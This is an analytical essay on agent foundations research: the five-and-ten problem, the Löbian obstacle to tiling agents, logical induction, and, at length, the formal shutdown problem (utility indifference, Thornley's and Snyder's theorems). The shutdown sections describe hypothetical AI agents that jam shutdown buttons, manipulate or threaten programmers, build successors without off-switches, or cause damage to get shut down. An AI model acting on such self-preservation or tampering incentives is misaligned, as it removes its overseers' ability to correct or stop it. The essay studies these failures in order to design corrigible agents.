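Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, use particular puzzles to show where current concepts fail. They compare two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei is playing a video game, which he can hold entirely in his head, and because he is outside it he never has to think about himself. Emmy is part of the world she is trying to change, so she is smaller than it and made of the same material. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a mathematical model of an agent that considers every computable environment and picks the actions with the highest expected reward, describes Alexei well. But AIXI isn't computable itself, so it can't be part of any environment it considers. There is no comparable theory of Emmy. Demski and Garrabrant divide what is missing into decision theory, world-models that fit inside the agent, delegation to successors, and keeping an agent's own parts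 from working against it.

One decision theory puzzle in agent foundations is about an agent that can take a five-dollar or a ten-dollar bill and cares only about money. It should obviously take the ten. But if the agent knows itself well enough to be certain that it will, then to work out what it would get by taking the five, it has to divide by the probability that it takes the five, which is zero.

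An agent that reasons by proof can do even worse. Demski and Garrabrant describe one that searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the five I get x, and if I take the ten I get y". It takes the five if it finds a proof of such a statement with x larger than y, and otherwise it takes the ten. Given enough time to search, this agent takes the five.

The reason is a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. It applies to any reasonably strong proof system, such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. If such a system proves "if φ is provable, then φ is true" for some sentence φ, then it also proves φ.

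Let φ be "if the agent takes the five it gets 5, and if it takes the ten it gets 0". Suppose φ is provable. Then the agent finds the proof and takes the five. It gets 5, so the first half of φ is true. The second half is also true, because the agent doesn't take the ten, and in logic "if A then B" is true whenever A is false. So if φ is provable, it's true. The proof system can verify all of this, so by Löb's theorem it proves φ. The agent finds the proof and takes the five.

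Demski and Garrabrant admit to cheating slightly by making the ten the default. If an agent acts on the first proof it finds, its choice depends on the order of its search. Still, every step of the reasoning is valid, and the result is absurd. The problem is probably the logical "if", which doesn't capture what people mean when they ask what would happen if they did something else.

MIRI's *Embedded Curiosities*, the essay that closes the online version of *Embedded Agency*, concludes that people are working with "the wrong basic concepts". It also warns against trying to link each puzzle directly to a way an AI system might fail. Nobody at MIRI expects a future AI to lose five dollars as the agent in the five-and-ten problem does. The puzzle matters because whoever resolves it properly will probably need a better concept of choice. That makes it a poor subject for a target prize. A sponsor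 who offered money for an agent that reliably takes the ten would receive a one-line program that always takes the ten. The sponsor could add conditions to rule that program out, but knowing which conditions to add is most of the problem.

### Tiling agents

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff posed a more precise problem in 2013. They asked how an agent could trust a successor it builds, when that successor will build another, and so on. They called such agents "tiling" because the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. The parent shouldn't have to predict everything the successor will do, because a successor is most useful when it can find good actions that the parent can't.

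Suppose that parent and successor use the same proof system, T, and that each acts only after finding a proof in T that the action is safe. The parent's reasoning then gets stuck:

1. The parent reads the successor's code and proves that the successor will take an action only if T proves that the action is safe.
2. The parent wants to conclude that whatever the successor does will be safe.
3. For this it needs to know, for every action the successor might take, that if T proves the action safe, then the action is safe.
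4. By Löb's theorem, T can prove this about an action only if T also proves outright that the action is safe.

So the parent would have to find a safety proof for each of the successor's possible actions, which defeats the purpose of delegating. It can't avoid this by adopting a general rule that whatever its own system proves is true, because Löb's theorem would then let it prove every sentence, including the claim that unsafe actions are safe.

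The theorem is easier to believe once you see its proof. Let L be a sentence that amounts to "if L is provable, then φ" (arithmetic allows this kind of self-reference). If L is provable, then T also proves that L is provable, since T can check proofs. Combining this with L gives a proof of φ, so if L is provable, φ is too. Now suppose that T proves "if φ is provable, then φ". Then T can also prove "if L is provable, then φ". This is L itself, so L is provable. T can check that too, so it proves φ.

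One way around the obstacle is to give the successor a system that can prove less than its parent's. A parent whose axioms include "whatever T proves is true" can trust a successor that uses only T. But each generation loses one such layer of trust, so a parent that starts with ten layers runs out after ten generations. The opposite mistake is to trust future selves without reason. An agent that has to press a button at some point can then put it off every day, trusting that it will press the button later, and never press it. Demski and Garrabrant want a theory that avoids both failures.

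Wentworth thinks MIRI set the problem up wrongly. In *The Plan* he says that agents that copy themselves immediately strike him as a baseline model for evolution. He would start with agents that reproduce exactly, add small mutations, and compare the results with real evolution. Nobody trying to understand evolution would begin with proof systems that prove things about other proof systems. He thinks MIRI chose that setup because it had in mind one kind of AI, whose guarantees survive when it modifies itself. He expects a more general theory to be more useful, and also easier to find because biology, economics and machine learning offer plenty of data.

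Researchers wanted proofs for a reason, though. An AI system that rewrites itself a million times, with a one-in-a-million chance of a serious mistake each time, has about a 63% chance of making at least one. Evolution tolerates failure rates that would be unacceptable here. Wentworth also gives no results from the evolutionary version, so his complaint is partly a prediction about which question will be fruitful. A commenter under *seeking collaborators*, a call for help with research on tiling, has a different doubt and would rather avoid the Löbian obstacle by assuming a "fixed meta level", meaning that the learning algorithm stays the same while the AI it trains becomes very powerful.

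In 2018 Soares reported that he had stumbled across a solution to the original version of the problem while working mainly on something else. He promised a paper "soon. Or, at least, eventually." But in 2019 Demski and Garrabrant wrote that the results so far covered only limited kinds of decision-making, such as aiming for a good-enough outcome rather than the best one.

Later researchers asked the question about a different kind of agent. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) study agents that maximise expected utility instead of looking for proofs. They credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing in 2013 that the Löbian obstacle doesn't apply to agents who reason probabilistically. Armstrong didn't show that such agents would tile. Demski and colleagues sketch basic tiling results for several versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses how it will react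 to evidence as if it hadn't seen the evidence yet.

A prize offered in 2013 for the original tiling problem might therefore have gone to Soares in 2018, and people would still be asking when an agent can trust its successor. This is fairly good evidence for the premise, because the problem was stated precisely and somebody eventually reported a solution, yet the field went on to ask a different question.

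### Logical induction

Work on logical uncertainty went better. Two months after MIRI announced a breakthrough on it, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) published *Logical Induction*, which gives a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that no one has yet proved or refuted.

Ordinary probability theory can't represent uncertainty about the result of a calculation you haven't done. Consider the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If it's true, it follows logically from every statement, including 1 + 1 = 2. In probability theory, a statement can't be less probable than anything that implies it, so someone who is certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must also be certain about the digit. But a sensible person who hasn't calculated the digit would give the claim a probability of about 10%. The statistician I. J. Good recognised this problem in 1950.

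Garrabrant and colleagues write that it was "not clear what would count as a satisfactory solution". They collected 17 properties that people had asked for, often decades earlier. Some are modest, such as the requirement that a computer be able to carry out the method. Another is that the reasoner should become certain of a true general claim as it sees more and more of the cases. No method can have both of these properties and a third, consistency in the limit, so no solution could meet the whole list.

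They built their criterion on one of the properties, that a good reasoner shouldn't be open to exploitation in bets. The criterion involves a market that sells shares in mathematical statements. A share is worth $1 if its statement is true and nothing if it's false, so its price works as a probability. Each day someone publishes a few more theorems, and traders buy and sell. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses are limited but its possible gains are not, judged by every possibility the published theorems haven't yet ruled out. A *logical inductor* is a series of prices that no efficient trader can exploit, where an efficient trader is one that can work out its trades in polynomial time.

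Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof comes out on day 10, the trader has never had more than $5 at risk. By day 100 it has paid $50 for shares worth $100, and it keeps gaining 50 cents a day. The trader exploits this market, so these prices don't form a logical inductor.

Self-reference needs special care because a statement can be true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. Traders should buy it below that price, when it's true, and sell it at 50 cents or more, when it's false. If they could switch abruptly from buying to selling, no price would settle the market. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require trades to change continuously with prices. A trader who buys at one price and sells at a higher one must then do neither at some price in between.

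The same idea lets them construct an inductor. Their algorithm goes through the efficient traders one by one, gives each a limited budget, and combines their trades into a single firm, which adds more traders every day. It then chooses prices at which the firm can gain at most a tiny amount. If any member could exploit the market, the firm could too, so no member can.

Many properties follow from this one criterion. The inductor's prices converge and are logically consistent in the limit. If a fast program generates theorems that are hard to prove, the inductor eventually learns to price each new one near $1 long before the proof appears. If the digits of π are hard to predict, it learns to assign a probability of about 10% to the claim that a given distant digit is 7. It also learns to estimate its own current probabilities accurately and to trust its future ones more. Garrabrant and colleagues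 designed the algorithm only to be computable and hard to exploit, and ten more of the 17 properties followed.

*Logical Induction* calls its algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". The guarantees hold in the long run, and no program can calculate how long the price of a given theorem will take to approach $1. Such a program could be used to decide whether any statement is provable, which Church and Turing proved impossible. A logical inductor also doesn't determine what is worth thinking about, so it can't by itself determine what an agent should do.

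### What came of it

Even admirers of logical induction describe a modest result, which fits one commenter's impression that its techniques didn't carry over to other problems. Soares thinks it gives "at least a clue" about why mathematicians say "probably". He quotes Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member, who notes that it involved only a moderate amount of mathematics and no practical engineering, and that MIRI's excitement about it makes sense only to someone who values deconfusion.

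Later researchers did build on it, or at least argue with it:

- *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) takes up decision-making, which logical induction left out. It says roughly that a rational agent with limited computing power should keep testing every efficiently computable hypothesis and follow those that keep their promises of high reward.
- *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) calls logical induction the "crown jewel" of work on logical uncertainty, and considers bets on claims that nobody may ever be able to settle.
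- *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) takes a rival approach. A logical inductor gives more weight to algorithms that have predicted well so far, whereas this paper wants estimates that follow from arguments about the particular quantity.
- Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, recommends logical induction to mathematicians as a way for a program to estimate what another program will do before it can prove anything.

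*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* comes closest to using logical induction as an exemplar. Both have a single criterion that a limited computer can meet, and a range of sensible behaviour follows from it. Levine, however, gives the commenter some support, because the open problem at the end of that part of the survey is about Löb's theorem and doesn't involve logical induction.

Later work has also built on other answers from the same group. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, cites *Logical Induction* but mainly develops reflective oracles, another item on Soares's list of MIRI's successes. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it, and may answer at random where any definite answer would lead to a contradiction. Kusum shows that a predictor with such an oracle can learn a rule that covers only part of its data.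 For example, it can learn that every even-numbered bit repeats the one before, even if the odd-numbered bits follow no computable pattern.

Some people did find a use for logical induction, but the charge is fair if the comparison is with Turing machines or Shannon's information theory, which both engineers and theorists took up.

### Whether questions come apart from answers

The argument against prizes has to assume both that good questions carry most of the value and that people can find them separately from answering them. If researchers discover good questions mainly by trying to answer worse ones, a prize for an answer also pays for some of that discovery.

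Logical induction fits the second claim poorly. Before 2016, nobody knew whether any computable method could produce prices that no efficient trader can exploit. Such prices might have been uncomputable, like the prior in Sawin and Demski's proof. Garrabrant and colleagues constructed a computable inductor that produces them, and made the criterion convincing by proving how much followed from it. People learned from these results that asking for such prices was the right question.

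Soares's historical examples support the same conclusion. Michael Faraday had good intuitions about electromagnetism but could convey them only through hundreds of pages of notes and diagrams. James Clerk Maxwell found the language to express them in a few lines. Although this was a clear case of deconfusion, the Berlin Academy offered its prize for showing that Maxwell was right.

Defenders of the premise can reply that people can often see that a question is wrong without answering it. Armstrong didn't need a theory of tiling to notice that the Löbian obstacle depends on reasoning by proof, and Wentworth could see that MIRI's setup didn't fit bacteria. This is a good reply, but it only covers rejecting a question, which can be quick. Showing that a question is the right one seems to require at least some answers.

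Work on a doubtful question can also help answer a different one. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, who posed the tiling problem, are among six people who applied Löb's theorem to the prisoner's dilemma. Levine describes their program, FairBot, which can read its opponent's code and cooperates if and only if it can prove that the opponent will cooperate with it. When two FairBots play each other, if there is a proof that both cooperate, each will find the proof it needs and cooperate. So the statement "both cooperate" is true if it's provable. By Löb's theorem it is provable, so both programs cooperate rather than waiting for each other forever, as one might expect.

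FairBot also never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it, as long as the proof system proves only true statements about the programs. Because its choice depends on what the opponent does rather than how the opponent is written, it can cooperate with the same algorithm in another programming language, one of the cases that worried Soares and Fallenstein. Others have since checked such results by computer. Levine asks how long the proofs must be for two FairBots with a limit on proof length to cooperate, which is a very well-posed problem.

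A comment under *Research Hamming Questions* describes a way to work in a confused field. Researchers pick something that would be easy if they understood what was going on, and try to do it. A solution is welcome, but the main aim is to learn from the attempt. On this view, a list of problems can be useful even if every problem on it is somewhat wrong.

This gives less support to the case for target prizes. A prize for the tiling problem would have paid whoever solved it as stated. It would have paid nothing for Armstrong's remark, which probably did more to improve the question.

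### Experiments and the value of the frame

Some critics within AI safety think their colleagues give too much weight to the idea of a pre-paradigmatic field. They point out that Kuhn's account rests largely on his own case studies. Physicists without a paradigm could disagree even about what counted as progress, whereas people in AI safety mostly agree that they want a very capable AI that is good for humanity and are confused about how to get it. A theory of agents may also turn out to be more like biology than physics, with most of the work coming after researchers roughly understand the subject. These critics would rather learn from complex engineering projects such as the Apollo programme.

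But the Apollo engineers already had Newtonian mechanics. Soares mentions a story by Yudkowsky in which people try to reach the Moon before anyone has discovered it or calculus. Wentworth says that no reasonable amount of work on the range of gliders will get anyone to the Moon, and that people who agree on a goal may still be unable to tell whether a given step brings them closer. He still sees a role for engineering. Failed attempts to build amplifiers led to the first decent understanding of semiconductors, and he would like to build a "thermometer of abstraction", a device that measures which abstract concepts a system uses. MIRI also changed its methods. By 2018 it was writing software to test its intuitions, and Soares thought this work showed researchers where to go next more clearly than the 2014 agenda had.

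The sharper criticism is that agent foundations involves no experiments. In *Agent foundations*, Altair says that being asked what experiments he plans is like being asked why he hasn't soldered up a prototype. He thinks that people in Charles Babbage's time could have worked out the theory of computation without transistors, given enough motivation. The anonymous critic in the comments calls this example a selection effect, because people remember the elegant mathematics that later proved useful and forget the far larger amount that didn't. The critic adds that computation may be unusually easy to formalise neatly. Another commenter replies that people forget most experiments too, and that pure thought gave science some of its best concepts, such as Einstein's treatment of simultaneity. The critic answers that those ideas succeeded because scientists then tested them.

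The critic has the stronger argument. Einstein's case shows that people can find a concept without a new experiment, but it doesn't show that they can tell good concepts from bad ones that way. Altair's own precedent is also weaker than he suggests. He writes that Turing was trying to understand computation so that people could build better computers. A commenter who has read Andrew Hodges's biography objects that Turing was working on the Entscheidungsproblem, a question somebody else had already stated.

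A third commenter compares the field to string theory, because both study things that nobody can test, in this case idealised superintelligent systems. Altair replies that this misunderstands him, and that he wants a theory that makes testable predictions about current and near-future systems. The commenter answers that such predictions have persistently failed to appear. There is at least one loose example, though, and it apparently held up. Another participant, drawing on Solomonoff's theory of induction, predicted that language models would do reasonably well, without extra training, at predicting data drawn from the theory's central distribution.

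Altair also argued in 2025 that experiments on existing AI models wouldn't help him, because the models didn't display what he was trying to understand. His argument is harder to maintain now. Levine reports that in July 2026 hundreds of AI agents took part in hacking the website Hugging Face to pursue a goal another AI agent had given them. A theory of goals ought to apply to that case.

Altair's best reply is about timing. He says that he constantly worries about whether his assumptions match reality, and that he will look for ways to apply a theory once he has one that makes strong claims. After more than three years he had no such theory to check, and he wouldn't be surprised to need a few more years. That is a reasonable answer to a demand for experiments, but it leaves anyone who wants to know whether he is asking the right questions with neither theorems nor predictions to go on.

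## The shutdown problem as a well-posed subproblem

Altair has no theorems yet, but researchers have had theorems for over ten years on the narrower question of how to build a capable agent that lets people turn it off. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) took this question from the corrigibility topic on MIRI's list and stated it mathematically, calling it the shutdown problem. They didn't expect anyone to attach their shutdown button to a real machine, but thought a small formal model would help people understand corrigibility more generally.

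It is easy to program a simple machine to stop when somebody presses a button. It is harder when an agent is capable enough to think of disabling its shutdown code, talking the programmers out of pressing the button, or building other agents that have no button. Almost any goal gives it a reason to do these things, because it can't pursue the goal once it has been shut down. The AI researcher Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot that has to stay on to fetch the coffee.

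### Two utility functions and a button

In the 2015 model, the agent acts, the programmers either press the button or don't, and the agent acts again. There are two utility functions. One of them, N, is the programmers' first attempt at writing down what they want the agent to do, and it may contain mistakes. The other, S, rewards shutting down. The problem is to combine them into a single function U, so that an agent maximising U meets five requirements:

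1. It shuts down if the programmers press the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent a press.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to get somebody else to press it.
4. It builds other agents, including its own successors, only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, it maximises N.

The obvious approach is to use N if nobody presses the button and S if somebody does. Suppose a robot's normal work is worth 10, and the programmers will press the button with probability 0.5. By giving up work worth 1, the robot can jam the button, which lowers the probability to 0.1, or behave alarmingly, which raises it to 0.9. Its expected utilities then depend on its reward for shutting down:

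| Action | Reward 0 | Reward 10 | Reward 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Jam the button | 8.1 | 9.1 | 10.1 |
| Behave alarmingly | 0.9 | 9.9 | 18.9 |

With a reward of 0 the robot jams the button, and with a reward of 20 it tries to get itself shut down. Soares and colleagues prove that preventing a press always becomes attractive once the reward is low enough, and causing one always becomes attractive once it is high enough, even when the action involves a loss. Seeking a press can be harmful too, because an agent that can't reach its own button might deliberately do damage so that the programmers press it.

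A reward of 10 works because it makes shutting down worth exactly as much as carrying on. Any reward between 7.75 and 10.25 also works, since the robot incurs a penalty for tampering. If that penalty were only 0.1, the range would shrink to between about 9.78 and 10.03. The right reward also depends on the value of the robot's work, which can change by chance. If the work is suddenly worth 15, a reward of 10 is too low and the robot jams the button.

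### Utility indifference

Stuart Armstrong proposed a correction that keeps the reward up to date. In the version that Soares and colleagues study, U equals N if nobody presses the button and S + f(a) if somebody does, where a is the agent's first action. The correction f(a) has to make the two cases equally good in expectation:

E[S | press, a] + f(a) = E[N | no press, a]

Here E[N | no press, a] is the expected value of N after action a if nobody presses the button, and E[S | press, a] is the expected value of S if somebody does. Solving for the correction gives

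f(a) = E[N | no press, a] − E[S | press, a]

Let p be the probability of a press after action a. The agent's expected utility is p times its value given a press, plus (1 − p) times its value given no press. Both values now equal E[N | no press, a], so their weighted average does too, whatever p is. For the robot, leaving the button alone is worth 10 and either kind of tampering is worth 9, whatever the original reward was. It won't give up any utility to change the chance of a press. Once a press has happened, the robot can no longer change f(a), so it maximises S and shuts down.

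This handles the simple cases of tampering, but Soares and colleagues found two serious failures, one of which involves other machines. Suppose the robot writes software for heavy machinery on a building site. The project is worth 10 without an emergency stop and 9.9 with one, because the stop takes time to write. S is 0 if everything halts after a press and −1,000 if the machines keep running. If the robot leaves the stop out, the correction is 10 − (−1,000) = 1,010, so its utility after a press is −1,000 + 1,010 = 10. With the stop, its utility would be 9.9, so the robot leaves the stop out to gain 0.1, however bad the runaway machines would be.

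In the other failure, a coin is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and nothing if tails. Watching the coin has an expected utility of 5. But the agent can also build a small arm that presses the shutdown button if the coin lands tails. Then the button stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so the expected value of N given no press is 10, and the agent builds the arm. It acts as if arranging to shut down after bad news could prevent the bad news. An agent without access to its own button might instead commit to a destructive act whenever it's unlucky.

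Soares and colleagues suspected that counterfactual reasoning could fix the coin case. The agent would ask what would happen if nobody pressed the button, rather than what is likely given that nobody did. They thought the building site was harder, because the correction works by compensating the agent for whatever it loses through shutdown. The building site also revealed a tension in their requirements, which left open how much the agent should spend on keeping itself able to shut down. An agent that simply maximises N before a press won't spend anything on emergency stops, but one that preserves its shutdown behaviour at all costs might spend everything it has on checking that it can still shut down.

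These failures were useful, unlike the failed horoscopes of Kuhn's astrologers, because each showed which part of the design was responsible and what a better design would have to do.

### Thornley's theorems

Perhaps the trouble comes from maximising expected utility. Soares and colleagues suggested that a solution may have to abandon that framework, but they didn't know what could replace it. The philosopher Elliott Thornley asked how much of it would have to be abandoned. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley 2024), which grew out of a prize contest entry, derives similar trouble from weaker assumptions. Thornley asks for an agent that shuts down when somebody presses the button, doesn't try to prevent or cause a press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently.

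The agent in his first theorem can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. The theorem has six conditions:

- The agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on which other options it has.
- It thinks at least one step ahead.
- It doesn't care, in itself, whether it has tried to tamper with the button.
- If it is indifferent between two outcomes, it doesn't mind moving probability from one to the other.
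- Its preferences are transitive, so if it likes X at least as much as Y and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- It prefers one outcome to another exactly when it would rather have a higher chance of the first and a lower chance of the second.

Thornley proves that such an agent will reliably try to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers the outcome without a press, and try to cause a press if it prefers the outcome with one. To be safe, the agent must therefore have no preference between the two outcomes.

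Useful agents will rarely be like that if their preferences are complete. Completeness means that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent, in which case the slightest improvement to one would make the agent prefer it. Thornley works through the simplest case in *MLAB Talk on the Shutdown Problem*. An agent whose job is to discover facts prefers a long life with five discoveries to a long life with four. If it is indifferent between a short life and the long life with four, it must prefer the long life with five to the short one, so it has a reason to prevent the button from being pressed. If it is indifferent between the short life and the long life with five, it must prefer the short life to the long one with four, so it may try to get the button pressed. When short and long lives can each contain anything from zero to five discoveries, the agent can lack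 a preference in at most six of the 36 possible pairings of a short life with a long one.

Thornley's last theorem shows that a patient agent may tamper to avoid shutdown even when it must sacrifice discoveries to do so. A useful agent should give up 50 discoveries now for 101 at the next step. Suppose it is also indifferent between shutting down immediately and running for one more step with no discoveries. It then prefers no discoveries now and 101 at the next step to 50 now followed by shutdown. It would therefore sacrifice 50 discoveries to stop people from shutting it down, and a more patient agent would sacrifice more.

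### Why Thornley drops completeness

Any agent that leaves the button alone must violate at least one of these conditions. For each condition, Thornley asks whether people could train a useful agent to violate it, and whether that would help. An agent that doesn't think even one step ahead is useless. An agent that doesn't want better chances of getting what it prefers can hardly act sensibly. Armstrong's correction makes preferences depend on the available options, but it has the problems that Soares and colleagues found. Impatience helps only to the extent that it makes the agent less useful.

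Training the agent to dislike tampering, the most natural idea, may not prevent every kind of tampering. An agent that learns not to block the button may still mislead the people who want to press it, make threats, or build a decoy button. Its trainers can punish each of these methods and still not know whether it has learned to avoid tampering in general or just the methods they thought of. Even a general aversion may be too weak when the agent gets an unusually good opportunity to tamper.

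That leaves completeness. An agent has a preferential gap between two options if it prefers neither and a small improvement to one of them doesn't change this. In his talk, Thornley contrasts a choice between two envelopes, each containing three dollar bills, with a choice between careers in accounting and the circus. If one envelope gets an extra dollar, you'll want that one. But if you can't choose between the careers at certain salaries, an extra dollar a year for the accountant probably won't settle it. Giving each career a single utility can't represent this. If both had a utility of 7, the extra dollar would raise accounting above 7, and you'd prefer it to the circus.

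Thornley's contest entry already proposed using such gaps, and *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley 2025) develops the proposal. The agent should have preferences between possible lives of the same length but none between lives of different lengths, however much better one of them gets. Thornley uses "lack of preference" to mean only that the agent chooses at random.

This doesn't mean the agent resists shutdown at random. Outside simple training environments, allowing or resisting shutdown changes the probabilities of short and long lives but doesn't make any length impossible. Thornley argues that a competent agent won't give anything up to shift probability between outcomes it has no preference between. If an ice cream shop gives you a free ice cream and spins a wheel to choose the flavour, and you have no preference between the flavours, you won't bribe the owner to bias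 the wheel.

Suppose an agent that cares only about paperclips has two options:

- **Allow shutdown:** it makes 1 paperclip in a short life, with probability 0.9, or 3 in a long life, with probability 0.1.
- **Resist shutdown:** it makes 0 paperclips in a short life, with probability 0.1, or 2 in a long life, with probability 0.9.

An ordinary maximiser expects 1.2 paperclips from allowing shutdown and 1.8 from resisting, so it resists. Thornley's agent instead compares lives of the same length. Allowing shutdown gives it 1 paperclip rather than 0 in a short life and 3 rather than 2 in a long one, so it allows shutdown. The argument requires that resisting use up some of the agent's resources, but tampering will usually take at least some time or energy.

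Philosophers object that an agent with incomplete preferences can make a series of trades that each look acceptable and end up paying for an option it could have had for free. To avoid this, the agent might complete its own preferences. Thornley replies that it can instead make a plan and stick to it. Some philosophers think this is irrational, but people who want a safe machine only need to know that it's possible.

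### Snyder's circle

Maximilian Snyder, who entered the same contest, proved in *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem* that two attractive conditions conflict. *Weak indifference* requires the agent to prefer one action to another if it has higher expected utility both given a shutdown and given no shutdown. An agent that violates this condition gives up expected utility to change its chance of shutting down. *Sane pure bets* requires the agent to prefer the action with higher overall expected utility when two actions carry the same probability of shutdown.

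Snyder's own example involves bets on a war, delivered by a courier so eloquent that whichever king he visits will probably surrender. Four actions with simpler numbers show the same thing:

| Action | Utility if shut down | Utility if not | Probability of shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 11 | 0.9 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 0.1 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 0.1 |
| D | 3 | 3 | 0.9 |

The agent prefers A to B by weak indifference, because A is better by 1 in both cases. It prefers B to C by sane pure bets, because the two carry the same probability of shutdown and B's expected utility is 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, against 4 for C. It prefers C to D by weak indifference, because C is better by 1 in both cases. It prefers D to A by sane pure bets, because these two also carry the same probability of shutdown and D's expected utility is 3, against 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 11 = 2 for A. Its preferences therefore form a cycle.

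Snyder shows how to build such a case for any utility function that doesn't assign the same value to every outcome. Every proposed agent must therefore violate one of the conditions or have circular preferences. The same four actions show which condition each design violates. Thornley's agent ignores the effect of its action on the chance of shutdown, and the table is based on the assumption that it gives the two cases equal weight.

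| Agent | A | B | C | D | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary maximiser | 2 | 9 | 4 | 3 | Weak indifference (it prefers B to A) |
| Utility indifference | 11 | 10 | 4 | 3 | Sane pure bets (it prefers A to D) |
| Thornley's agent | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | Sane pure bets (it prefers A to D) |

Preferring A to D loses only 1 here, but the losses can be much larger. Snyder points out that an agent with Armstrong's correction would accept a bet that creates one paperclip if nobody presses the button and destroys a million if somebody does, even when a press is very likely. Snyder recommends deciding in advance which condition to break and looking for a way to limit the damage.

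Several commenters doubt that the conditions are desirable. One imagines an AI that can raise human intelligence either through careful studies or with a quick virus that also makes people love the AI and never want to shut it down. Neither plan carries much risk of shutdown, so an AI that satisfies sane pure bets would choose the virus if it produces more utility. This is a good objection to treating the condition as part of what corrigibility means, but it doesn't affect the proof, which would still help people find the weak points in new designs. When another commenter suggested an agent that cares only about what happens while its switch is on, Snyder quickly identified the terrible bets it would take.

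### Whether judges would recognise a solution

These results are progress in a fairly ordinary sense. People can check the proofs without agreeing on what an agent is. Thornley assumes less than Soares and colleagues did, so his theorems cover more agents. Researchers now know that a fixed reward for shutting down won't work in general, that Armstrong's correction needs repair, and that it isn't worth looking for an agent that has sensible preferences and satisfies both of Snyder's conditions.

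Researchers also have something close to a shared test for new proposals. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) restates Thornley's three requirements and translates them into its own model, in which blocking must always be a worse choice when the human wants a shutdown. Other papers use different tests. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, calls a goal corrigible if it gives an AI system no incentive to avoid shutdown or proper changes to its goals. This definition leaves out the ban on seeking a shutdown. *Human Control* (2023) counts a shutdown problem as solved if the human's expected utility is at least zero. An agent that sometimes blocked the button but did enough good otherwise could pass that test and fail the others.

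Some of the terms are also less precise than they look. In the 2015 model, an action is bad if it sacrifices normal utility to change the chance that the button is pressed. Soares and colleagues admit that this definition includes some innocent behaviour, such as taking extra care over a subagent, which earns the programmers' trust. The definition also misses the arm that presses the button when the coin lands tails. "Shut down" is unclear because an agent in the middle of a construction project might endanger people nearby if it let go of its machines at once, but dismantling everything safely could take days.

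The requirement that the agent be competent causes a more serious disagreement. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that Thornley's kind of agent incurs a high "safety tax" in lost performance. If such an agent can collect a few coins in two steps, or extend its run to five steps and collect many more, it chooses between the two lengths at random, however many coins the longer run offers. Thorstad compares its reasoning to that of someone who refuses to pay taxes because, whether or not he ends up in jail, he'd rather have kept the money. This reasoning ignores that paying makes jail less likely.

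Thornley discusses a similar case, in which a shady character asks for $10 to protect your car. You should pay, because you prefer paying and having an intact windscreen to keeping the money and having a smashed one. Thornley says that his agent doesn't prefer long lives to short ones or vice versa, so it isn't making the mistake you would make by refusing to pay. That is a fair defence of the agent's consistency, but its user may strongly prefer that it run for longer, and presumably wants an agent that is competent by the user's standards.

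Judges could agree that a theorem is correct, and they'd probably agree that an agent that builds the arm has failed. I doubt they would agree as easily on a complete solution. A prize for settling whether any agent can satisfy Snyder's two conditions would have passed the recognisability test, but "solve the shutdown problem" passes it only if the sponsor also specifies what counts as tampering and how much competence the agent may lose.

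### Shutdown and the rest of corrigibility

Shutdown is only part of corrigibility. Soares and colleagues also want an agent to accept changes to its goals, avoid deceiving its programmers, and repair its safety measures or at least report that they are broken. Max Harms, who manages the corrigibility research fund, objected in 2026 that many people reduce corrigibility to a narrow behaviour, such as shutting down on request or obeying commands. Harms regards it as a broad disposition that includes pointing out flaws without being asked and favouring straightforward plans.

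On this view, a solution to the shutdown problem exactly as stated could still produce an agent that isn't corrigible. An agent with no incentive to cause its shutdown button to be pressed won't try to warn people that they ought to press it. Thorstad leaves the ban on causing a shutdown out of his version for a similar reason. He sees nothing obviously wrong with an agent that encourages people to shut it down before it causes a catastrophe.

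In *Simplifying Corrigibility*, Rubi Hudson replies to the general worry by narrowing the problem further. Hudson thinks the only essential requirement is that the agent doesn't resist shutdown or changes to its goals. This is the only part that is "anti-natural", meaning that it can't be straightforwardly captured by a ranking of how the world might end up. Programmers can write other desirable properties into the agent's goals. For example, it would be disastrous if a corrigible agent built an incorrigible one, but also if it steered an asteroid into the Earth or started a nuclear war. Hudson would prevent all of these by giving the agent a general preference for low-impact, reversible outcomes. Thornley cites Hudson's reasons for concentrating on shutdown.

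This is a good argument for working on shutdown separately, since two simpler problems are usually easier than one big one. It also makes Armstrong's correction look better, because the building site becomes a problem for the agent's other goals. But the coin is still a problem, and Hudson agrees that the correction isn't a promising solution on its own.

However, the reply replaces much of the original difficulty with that of defining low impact, which nobody has done satisfactorily. A commenter asks how anyone could tell from the physical state of the universe in a hundred years whether an AI system manipulated him in 2032. Hudson answers that the right tools don't exist yet, and that low-impact, reversible behaviour would only need to prevent manipulation for long enough to build a fully aligned AI. If the other properties are harder to add than Hudson thinks, a solution to the shutdown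 problem could be worth much less than it seems.

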